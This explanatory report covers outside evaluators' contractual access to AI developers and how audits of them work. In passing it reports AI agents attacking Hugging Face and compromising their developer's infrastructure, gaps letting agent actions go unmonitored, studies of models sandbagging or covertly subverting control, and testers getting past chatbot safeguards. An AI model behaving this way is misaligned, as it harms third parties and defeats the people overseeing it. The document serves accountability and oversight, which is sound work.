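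## What may outside evaluators see and publish under their contracts?

An outside evaluator can see and publish only what its contract with the developer allows. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to host embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer and have access to its internal systems and staff. Six researchers from METR can see most of what Anthropic's own risk staff see, and Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for narrower projects. In the best documented of these, OpenAI kept more control than Anthropic did over whom the evaluators talk to and how much evidence they publish.

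Until then, outsiders had mostly tested models shortly before release. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes outside teams applying their own methods to early versions of its models, going back to GPT-4. Such tests can show what a nearly finished model does, but they reveal little about how the company trained it or how staff use it internally. A model can also do harm before release.

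### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced METR's access on 15 October 2026. According to Infobae, a Spanish-language news site, six METR researchers received company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, the danger that a model acts against its developers' intentions. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture.

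Excluding architecture could hide something that matters for safety. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors read it for signs of misbehaviour. If Tarnbrook adopted a new design that made the model do more of its reasoning in a form people cannot read, an evaluator who could not see the design might notice that the written reasoning had become less informative but not learn why.

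METR also has a publication right, a contractual freedom to publish findings without the developer's approval. The right covers its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can require METR to redact only information in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information. If Tarnbrook had the same terms and removed a paragraph about a failed security test, its evaluator could write that the paragraph would embarrass Tarnbrook more than it would help a hacker. Readers still could not see the paragraph, but an attorney general would know to request it.

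METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the other two. Evaluators in the second tier get less access than METR but have similar publication rights. Those in the first and lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the first tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after that review. In the meantime, readers of a favourable review from SecureBio should bear in mind that Anthropic could have blocked an unfavourable one.

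Anthropic has allowed criticism before. In May, METR (2026) published a review of part of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, its reviewers had seen five passages that Anthropic left out of the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. But the terms announced in October were hard to negotiate. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets, and that Anthropic had recently become more open.

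### Are six people enough?

Anthropic compares the arrangement with banking supervision, in which regulators station resident examiners inside the largest banks to spot risks before they harm the public. In the United States, these examiners work for the government. A bank cannot choose them or refuse them its records, and the regulator can order it to change its practices. Anthropic, by contrast, chose METR and can withhold the excluded information, and METR cannot order it to do anything. However, METR can publish reports, while US law keeps bank examiners' reports confidential.

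Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that the comparison with banks is unfavorable to Anthropic, because large banks have whole teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of established practice. He argues that six people with an employee's access face an employee's volume of documents. They would spend most of their time keeping up while also designing their own tests, he says, and would leave something unreviewed. Krell still prefers the arrangement to having none. John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security, was much more enthusiastic and hoped other developers would copy it.

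Six people do not have to read everything if they choose their questions well, but a METR report would then cover only those questions, and METR would need to tell readers what it had not examined. Anthropic could also widen coverage by moving SecureBio and others up a tier. It is in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face, and also works with Faculty, Accenture's AI business.

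### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's announcement that assessors would receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems, discussions with staff, and checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training). An evaluator at OpenAI agrees on a question with the company and gets the access that question requires, whereas METR has general access at Anthropic, with some exclusions.

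**Apollo Research** studies whether models deceive people or evade control. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces the main terms. Apollo will assess four claims about "subversion", in which a model covertly works against its developers' intentions:

- training did not give models an incentive for subversion;
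- demanding tests do not elicit it;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

This is closer to an audit than most outside testing is, because Apollo starts from stated claims and reports whether the evidence supports them. But it covers only the models and periods that the two parties agreed on. OpenAI may also withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI agreed not to withhold data merely because it was unfavourable, but an outsider would find it hard to tell whether a refusal on security grounds was sincere.

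Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved, although Apollo can suggest candidates. If anyone else approaches Apollo's researchers, the researchers must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

Apollo will publish two reports with its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

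Suppose Tarnbrook agreed to the same terms and an approved engineer told the evaluator that her team had ignored an alarm. If the evaluator found the alarm in the logs, it could report that finding, subject to redaction. If the logs were incomplete, it would have to ask Tarnbrook to attest to the engineer's account. If Tarnbrook declined, the evaluator could report the refusal and explain how this limited its conclusions, but it could not repeat what the engineer had said.

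According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, Apollo thinks a truly independent evaluation requires the same access an employee has, including all useful data and logs, even if a developer would prefer to hide unfavourable information. Apollo described the pilot as an ambitious first step towards that.

**Goodfire**, which works on interpretability (the study of how models work internally), will analyse OpenAI's models during training to find faults and improve alignment. OpenAI calls its own researchers the "primary audience" for the findings, though Goodfire will also publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work for OpenAI. It may well make the models safer, but it resembles consulting more than an audit.

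**METR** has the most freedom of the four. Within the agreed access and resources, it will set its own priorities and design its own experiments. It will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for success at tasks. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to a second METR assessment of the systems that monitor its models. The scope of that assessment was still under discussion, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026).

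Transluce will examine whether the safety evaluations that OpenAI runs after training are good enough. Infobae reports that in 2027 it plans to study how OpenAI uses the results to decide whether a model is ready for release. The second study could matter more to outsiders, since a company can run excellent tests and then ignore the results.

### Did OpenAI keep Altman's pledge?

In September Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators and give them "employee-like access" to internal systems. Several researchers think the November agreements fall well short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new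 AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She values these conversations because employees can tell evaluators what they have missed.

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements. He considers the four organisations credible and their investigations valuable, and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to sign. But he says the agreements do not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI linked them to the White House Accord, which asks for much less, and did not mention the pledge. Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that OpenAI is backing away from the pledge, though he hopes he is wrong and that the pilot will lead to broader access.

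OpenAI responds that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. A spokesperson told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, wrote that the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

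OpenAI called the agreements a first phase, but Altman's promise had no deadline, so it is hard to say when OpenAI will have broken it. For now, nobody at the four organisations appears to have the general access that Anthropic gave METR a month earlier.

### OpenAI's earlier commissions

The November agreements still improve on the terms OpenAI offered during the summer. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to study how the agents had behaved. It separately hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings of its own investigation, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. OpenAI's report and the one by METR and Redwood came out on 26 August.

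Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher working for METR as a contractor spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their terms in detail. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, though Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the start as 7 July, the date from which nearly all the transcripts come. The investigators were not to examine earlier incidents in training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the quality of the company's investigation, or its plans to prevent a repeat.

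Within those limits, OpenAI was fairly generous. It planned a two-day visit, then invited the investigators back twice to fill gaps they had identified. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and reviewed about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. METR took no payment, in line with its standard policy, but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

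OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a high-level description of the scope and terms. The investigators' private report included more than 100 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so some of the others appear as paraphrases. At the top of the report, METR states that, except where the text notes it, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions. That statement helps readers, but they have to trust METR that it is true.

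METR acknowledges other weaknesses in the report. The investigators could not read all the transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents, whose errors they sometimes took a while to notice. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. These limitations give some support to Krell's worry about small teams and large volumes of material. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR revised its emphasis and tone as well as its accuracy.

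METR also admits that it relies on good relationships with developers and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It writes that these considerations affected some of its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its substantive conclusions. A developer can therefore influence a report without a veto if the evaluator hopes to be invited back.

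The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a much broader inquiry that METR would like to see. Investigators would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the bad behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work, which could take weeks or months. The August report answered narrower questions, so it is not an outside verdict on OpenAI's response.

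A second exercise, from 21 July to 11 August, had stricter terms. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI's staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers worked on company devices that never left the building. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI says it has fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

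OpenAI received a 61-page report on the exercise, while the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. Apollo later negotiated better terms on this point, which at least allow it to explain how redactions limit its conclusions.

### The dismissed researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in a dispute over what they had shared with outsiders. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

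The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account. OpenAI suspected the three researchers of leaking information about its models' internal designs to an outside safety researcher. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal messages with that person to disappear. About a week later, the company dismissed all three. The disappearing messages could have been an attempt to hide a leak, but many people use them for ordinary privacy.

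The researchers deny that they did anything wrong. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or when. He added that "talking to METR was my job." Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as a hint that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces or summarises their posts. On 8 October the researchers published a letter to the Safety and Security Committee and other OpenAI bodies. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), they wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

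All three had also raised concerns inside the company about new model designs that might be harder to understand or control. Korbak believes this was the real reason he was fired, and he feared that OpenAI would use the firings as a pretext to pull back from METR.

OpenAI replied on 9 October that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its statement refers to a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published" but gives no details. The company said it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that it generally keeps employment matters private. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints the statement in full.

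Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* is sympathetic to the three and reports that most outsiders who discussed the case believed them. But outsiders cannot settle the question, because they have not seen the messages and OpenAI has not published its evidence. OpenAI's November agreement shows that it did not abandon METR. It is harder to know whether OpenAI's remaining staff now feel able to speak openly with METR.

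### What staff may tell an evaluator

The dismissals show why it matters who may talk to an evaluator and on what terms. Suppose a Tarnbrook engineer knows that her team skipped a safety test. If Tarnbrook had adopted Anthropic's terms, she could tell the evaluator as she would tell a colleague, provided she avoided the excluded subjects. Under OpenAI's terms with Apollo, she could do so only if Tarnbrook had approved her. Otherwise the evaluator would have to involve Tarnbrook before discussing anything substantive with her, and she probably could not raise the matter discreetly. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would solve much of the problem.

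Whistleblower law only partly fills the gap. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act protects safety staff who report to the attorney general, a federal authority or people in the company with authority over the problem, but not those who report to a private evaluator. If the engineer gave METR confidential documents against company policy, she probably could not rely on the Act to save her job, even if it would have protected her for giving the same documents to the attorney general.

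Most laws against retaliation protect employees, and the developer does not employ an evaluator's staff. But the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets any individual disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law, without liability under trade secret law. An evaluator who found that Tarnbrook was breaking the law could therefore tell an attorney general. The Act would not let the evaluator publish the secret, and it would not stop Tarnbrook from cancelling the contract.

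Developers have a legitimate reason for confidentiality terms, since organisations like METR work with several competing companies at once. METR sorts information into six levels, from public to "internally siloed", which means that only a few of its staff may see it (METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026)). Under the agreement with Anthropic, the six researchers are separated from the rest of METR in this way. This makes leaks less likely and may persuade a developer to share more, but the researchers cannot freely ask METR colleagues to check their work.

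### The terms compared

The parties have described access and publication in more detail than payment or termination, even though an evaluator that fears losing access may soften its findings. The table also covers a pilot in which METR assessed several developers in February and March 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote a private report for each developer, and the developers then approved which non-public information METR could disclose in its public report.

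In the table, "unclear" means that public accounts do not settle the point.

| Arrangement | Access | Exclusions | Publication | Redaction | Payment | Termination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Close to that of Anthropic's risk staff | Customer data, privileged information, model architecture | No veto by Anthropic | Predefined categories; METR may dispute redactions publicly | METR's standard policy is to take none | Unclear |
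| SecureBio at Anthropic | Narrow review of one chapter | Anything outside the review | Needs Anthropic's approval | Covered by the approval | Unclear | Unclear |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Material relevant to four claims; approved staff | Whatever OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons | Two reports with independent conclusions | Confidential information, including evidence; Apollo may explain the effect | Unclear | Planned to last four months |
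| Hugging Face investigation, July and August 2026 | Six days on site; about 1,300 transcripts; nine researchers interviewed | Earlier incidents, later events and planned fixes | Public report | Any non-public information; METR could state whether important redactions remained | None, but about $400,000 in free model access | Ended with the report |
| Monitoring pilot at OpenAI, July and August 2026 | Internal code, documents and some staff, under escort | Unclear | Broad summary only | Sensitive information; evaluators could not independently disclose redactions | Unclear | Ended on 11 August |
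| METR's pilot with several developers, February and March 2026 | Most capable internal models and non-public information | Unclear | Public report by METR | Developers approved the release of non-public information | Unclear | Unclear |

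## How is an AI developer audited, and how much can limits on access hide?

An audit of an AI developer follows much the same steps as a financial audit. The auditor and the company agree on the claims, the criteria and the scope. The auditor then gathers evidence, tests the company's controls, grades the findings and writes a report, and should return later to check whether the company has fixed the problems. The company can restrict something at each step, and even a modest restriction can hide a lot. In the invented example below, a contract that withholds a fifth of the records cuts the auditor's chance of finding a breach from about 95% to 31%.

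### Agreeing on the claims, criteria and scope

Suppose Tarnbrook PBC hires an auditor to check its promise to run biological tests on every new model before release. The auditor first has to work out what the promise means. An update to an old model may or may not count as a new model. If Tarnbrook's staff use a model for two months before customers do, the release date could be when staff start using it or when customers do. Each narrow reading of the promise excludes some models or some failures from the audit.

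Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, call this kind of check a compliance review, as distinct from a review of whether the framework is adequate. They warn that a compliance review can become box-ticking when the commitments are vague enough to cover almost anything a company does. Companies could replace "may consult outside experts" with a rule about when they must, and the reviewer could list every commitment that was too unclear to check, as New York's S10373 would require. If Tarnbrook's framework is full of phrases like "where appropriate" and the audit report has no such list, the auditor probably decided privately what they meant.

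An audit's scope sets which models, teams, dates and risks the auditor will examine. Developers often keep it narrow, as OpenAI did with its outside assessors. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points to a footnote in which OpenAI admitted that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) The two sides may also disagree later about what they agreed. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo Research's head of research, complained that OpenAI was treating "one part of one model's training" as the full scope of Apollo's work. OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Outsiders can judge such a dispute only if the parties publish the scope in detail before the work starts.

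### Why auditors look beyond released models

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one part of it can mislead people about the rest. They call this an abstraction error, and it could happen at Tarnbrook in several ways. The public chatbot might behave well while staff use a riskier research model that customers never see. Tarnbrook could pass an audit in March and connect the chatbot to a web browser in April. A model that refuses dangerous requests in a single conversation might still help with them as part of a larger program that runs long chains of steps. And even if the public service is well protected, a thief could avoid Tarnbrook's filters by copying the model from a poorly guarded server. At least two leading developers have had AI research secrets stolen.

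Auditors should therefore examine the company's computing hardware and how it makes decisions, as well as its models and the software around them. Hardware records are useful because training a large model takes a lot of computing power. If Tarnbrook Compute LLC's chips ran for 50 million hours last year and the projects on its list account for 38 million, the auditor can ask what used the other 12 million. The answer may be innocent, such as thousands of small experiments, but without the records the auditor would not know to ask. Brundage and colleagues admit that this kind of accounting is hard to do well, and that in less thorough audits the auditor will have to trust the company's figures.

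An audit of the whole company takes longer and exposes more secrets, so a developer might reasonably start with one model. The result then applies only to that model. Readers can check whether the report names the systems the auditor left out, including any that only staff use.

### Gathering evidence

Homewood and colleagues sort evidence into four tiers, and Tarnbrook's promise shows why it matters which tiers an auditor sees. An organisation chart (structural evidence) would confirm that Tarnbrook has a biosecurity team. The written release procedure (procedural) would confirm that the team must approve each model. In an interview (operational), a team member might admit that the team sometimes signs the form after the release. The test logs (technical) would show the actual dates. If Tarnbrook supplied only the chart and the procedure, the auditor could truthfully report finding no breach.

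The most informative evidence is usually the most sensitive. Homewood and colleagues rate test results, system logs and internal messages as highly confidential, and organisation charts as much less so. But a company can often protect a secret without withholding it. Tarnbrook could let the auditor read the logs in a guarded room, or on a company laptop that records every file the auditor opens. Companies negotiating a merger use "clean teams", whose members may see the other side's secrets but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. When a report says the company withheld something for security reasons, it is worth checking whether the company offered any of these alternatives.

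A company can also give an auditor too many documents. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko interviews Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors "need access to people, primarily". Even the right people may hold back because they fear retaliation, worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement, or own shares and don't want a bad finding to delay a release. Homewood and colleagues suggest anonymous surveys and private interviews. A good audit report would show who chose the interviewees and whether a manager sat in.

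The company usually supplies the model that the auditor tests, so the auditor has to confirm that customers get the same version, with the same filters and tools. Ideally the auditor would also test a version without the filters, to find out what the model could do if someone got past them. The company should not keep the auditor's questions or train on them, because the next model might then pass by using memorized answers.

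Some models may also behave differently under examination. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. In August, the research lab Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the person asking seemed to work at an AI lab. Some older models' written reasoning showed that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that this recognition is no longer visible in newer models and that the field does not know how to solve the problem.

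Outsiders can test a released product without asking the company. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. Safeguards on all four platforms sometimes intervened, for instance by refusing requests or suspending accounts, but the investigators got past them and obtained information useful for an attack from each platform in less than 12 hours. No developer could narrow the scope or choose the questions. However, GAO saw only what a customer sees, and it acknowledged that it had run too few trials to reach statistical significance or compare the platforms.

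### Testing the controls

A control is a rule, procedure or technical measure that reduces a risk. Tarnbrook's promise could become a list of controls: the biosecurity team writes a test plan for each model, someone outside the product group runs the tests, and the release system blocks any model without a signed result. The auditor then checks whether a random sample of the controls worked. Homewood and colleagues think that staff find controls easier to follow than a vague framework, and that an auditor can identify exactly which one failed.

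The company often writes the list of controls, so it can make the audit easier. For example, a one-page report would satisfy the control "A test report exists for each model." The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, gives auditors more specific guidelines. To check the company's own auditing policy, they are told to look for training logs, find the date of the last review, and make sure the policy covers automatic model updates and retraining. Readers of a report on Tarnbrook should look for the full list of controls, who wrote it, and which ones the auditor did not test.

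An auditor can instead grade how well developed each process is, for example on a five-step scale. If a company has promised to forecast dangerous capabilities, it would be on the bottom step if it makes few or no forecasts, and on the middle step if it makes them consistently and uses them in management decisions. Homewood and colleagues think such grading probably goes beyond what a compliance review needs.

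### When a fifth of the records are missing

Tarnbrook's framework also requires its AI agents to stay within the permissions that staff give them. Tarnbrook records every task an agent performs, and it has 100,000 records from last year. In 1,000 of them, or 1%, the agent broke this rule, but nobody at Tarnbrook has noticed.

The auditor picks 300 records at random. Each one has a 99% chance of being clean, so the chance that all 300 are clean is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The auditor therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one breach.

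Now suppose the contract excludes 20,000 records from agents running on an unreleased model, because Tarnbrook considers that model a trade secret. The new model misbehaves more often, so these records contain 900 of the 1,000 breaches. The auditor can sample only the other 80,000, which contain 100 breaches, a rate of 0.125%. The chance of finding at least one in a sample of 300 is now 1 − 0.99875³⁰⁰, or about 31%.

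The auditor would need to check about 2,400 records to get back to a 95% chance of finding at least one breach. If each record takes ten minutes, that is 400 hours of work instead of 50. Yet about 65 records from the excluded group would have been enough, because 4.5% of the records in that group contain a breach.

If the auditor finds no breaches in the 300 records, they can conclude only that the breach rate in the 80,000 is probably no higher than 1%. They know nothing about the other 20,000. If all of those contain breaches, the rate for the whole company could be as high as 20.8%. "We found no breaches in a random sample of 300 records" would be true but very misleading unless the auditor also reported how many records the contract had excluded, and why.

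An AI agent could read all 80,000 records instead. If it caught half of the breaches and wrongly flagged 1% of the clean records, it would flag about 50 breaches and 800 clean records, which the auditor could check in about 140 hours. But an AI agent can make errors that are hard to notice, as METR's investigators found with the Hugging Face transcripts. If it always overlooks one kind of breach, giving it more records will not help it find that kind. It also cannot read the records that Tarnbrook withheld.

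### Grading, reporting and follow-up

The auditor next decides how serious each finding is. Homewood and colleagues describe simple pass or fail grades and scales that include "partially compliant". Grades for each control are harder to game than an overall score, which can hide the most important failure. If Tarnbrook passes 19 of 20 controls but fails the one on biological testing, "95% compliant" is a poor description, and Tarnbrook could raise the score further by adding easy controls.

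The company normally sees a draft of the audit report. It may need to correct factual errors, but it can also press for softer wording. Brundage and colleagues propose limiting its comments to set points in the process and, where appropriate, including its objections and the auditor's answers in the final record.

They also list what a report should contain:

- the scope, any exclusions, and the reason for each;
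- the level of assurance;
- the conclusions, with any reservations;
- the reasoning behind them;
- recommendations.

The company's board, relevant executives and, in some cases, regulators would get the full report. The public might get a summary, with a statement from the auditor that it is fair. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, evaluators should report enough for readers to judge the quality and limits of an evaluation and, where feasible, for other evaluators to repeat it.

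A financial auditor who cannot get enough evidence must qualify the opinion or decline to give one. Brundage and colleagues propose that safety auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without a good reason. If Tarnbrook would not explain why it withheld the 20,000 records, the auditor could report that the rule on permissions had probably failed in those records. The threat might persuade Tarnbrook to show them under tighter security.

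The company may also publish nothing. Many technology companies advertise a security certificate but show the report behind it only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. Suppose Tarnbrook commissions five reviews and publishes only the three that went well. Each published review may be accurate, but together they give a false picture. Outsiders seldom notice a missing report they never expected, but they would notice the gaps if Tarnbrook had announced a yearly schedule. Auditors can also write down their questions and measures of success before they see any results, which makes it harder to drop an embarrassing question later.

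After a bad finding, a company can carry on as before or delay certain actions, such as a release, until it has fixed the problem. Homewood and colleagues suggest that it decide in advance which failures would cause a delay. Otherwise it will make that decision when a delay is most expensive.

Someone also has to check that the repair works. Suppose the software that confines Tarnbrook's agents fails in 12% of trials, and the engineers' repair does nothing. There would still be a 68% chance of seeing no failures in three new trials, and about an 8% chance of seeing none in 20. A follow-up report should therefore include the number of trials and whether the auditor or the company ran them.

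### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how much an audit can rule out. They give their cost estimates "with very high uncertainty", and their feasibility dates are guesses made in January 2026.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor can still miss | Estimated cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
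| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | One system, in several versions and with its filters off; some internal documents; a few key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Several months or more | One or more systems in greater depth; safety documents, incident information and samples of logs; staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
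| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | Any system, process or decision, including the models' internal workings and staff messages about safety | Deception that involves collusion or tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Everything in AAL-3, plus tamper-evident records, hardware inspections and unannounced visits by several audit teams | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

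At AAL-1 the auditor largely takes the company's word. If Tarnbrook stated in writing that it had no other powerful models, the auditor would normally accept the statement. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first audits at this level.

An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, such as rerunning some of the company's own tests and checking that customers get the model that passed them. But the auditor still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone and that the samples are representative. Tarnbrook's missing records would make the samples unrepresentative even if Tarnbrook did not intend to hide anything.

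AAL-4 is for very high-stakes situations in which someone expects Tarnbrook to exploit every opportunity to cheat and so would not rely even on AAL-3. Brundage and colleagues borrow the idea from arms control, and think the United States and China might need AAL-4 to check each other's compliance with an AI safety agreement.

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the most capable. They say companies closest to the state of the art should aim for AAL-2 in the near term. The recommended minimum fits poorly with their argument for examining the whole company, since an AAL-1 audit covers one system and its conclusions soon go out of date. They accept that it reveals relatively little about the company as a whole, but think it is better than a company's assessment of itself. METR's current access at Anthropic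 probably includes much of what AAL-2 requires, but whether its reports reach that level will depend on how much of the evidence METR checks directly.

### Smaller reviews

A company that isn't ready for a full audit could start with a simpler, voluntary compliance review, of which Homewood and colleagues propose three versions.

| Choice | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
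| Reviewer | One of the four largest accounting firms | An accounting firm and an AI evaluation organisation | An accounting firm and several kinds of specialist |
| Evidence | Structural only, such as organisation charts and board minutes | Structural and procedural, with staff interviews | All four tiers |
| Method | Judge the framework as written | A short list of controls | A detailed list of controls |
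| Publication | Acknowledge that a review took place | Overall result; a private summary for customers, industry bodies and governments | Public summary; more detail in private |
| Response to failures | No delay | Delay some actions until the company complies in a few key areas | Delay some actions until it complies in more key areas |
| Timing | No schedule | Yearly | Yearly |

Accounting firms know how to run a review and protect secrets, but they know little about advanced AI. Evaluation organisations like METR know the models well, but as of May 2025 they had never done a compliance review. It therefore makes sense to pair the two, though the evaluators' expertise would be wasted if they saw only organisation charts.

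Homewood and colleagues think leading developers could manage either of the two simpler versions as a first attempt. The minimalist review might help a board find out who is responsible for what, but it would not catch Tarnbrook's biosecurity team signing forms late. The public would learn only that a review had happened.

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the developers' industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, describes a narrower role for outsiders. It covers tests of models and safeguards, but not broader audits or checks on compliance with regulation. It says outsiders can confirm the developer's work, test the model with their own methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks. Confirming might mean rerunning a test when a model scores just under a danger threshold, or asking whether a test meant to measure weapons skills measures general biology instead. If Tarnbrook hired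 virologists to write its biological test, the test would probably improve, but the virologists would not be checking Tarnbrook's work. A press release saying that "outside experts took part in our safety testing" could mean that they checked the developer's work or only that they helped with it.

The Forum also advises developers to give assessors "only the minimum information necessary". This protects trade secrets, but the developer has to judge what is necessary before anyone knows where the problem is. Brundage and colleagues also tie access to the purpose of the audit, but would let auditors widen their inquiry as they learn more. That freedom would help at Tarnbrook only if it extended to the excluded records, because the auditor could not tell from the 80,000 visible ones that the rest were worse.

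### Can audits keep pace with the models?

Suppose Tarnbrook updates its chatbot every two weeks and an audit takes six. By the time the auditor finishes, Tarnbrook has changed the product three times. METR and Redwood had a similar problem in their summer review of OpenAI's monitoring system. They assessed the system as it stood on 21 July, while OpenAI was already expanding it, and their public summary came out on 22 October, according to Reuters. GAO ran its tests in spring and released the results in November.

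Brundage and colleagues would set how often something is checked by how quickly it changes, much as Gomez and colleagues proposed for internal audit. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, and review training runs, releases and serious incidents as they happen. Automated monitoring would cover whatever can change overnight, such as the chatbot's filters.

Each conclusion would lapse after an important change to the model, its settings or its uses. If Tarnbrook connected its chatbot to a web browser, the auditor would flag or downgrade the old result until someone had reviewed the new feature. Aviation approvals and security certificates already work similarly, but AI products change far more often than aircraft, and nobody has agreed on how large a change should trigger a new review. Tarnbrook would almost never have a valid audit if every change counted,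 and it would be tempted to call most changes minor if it made that decision itself.

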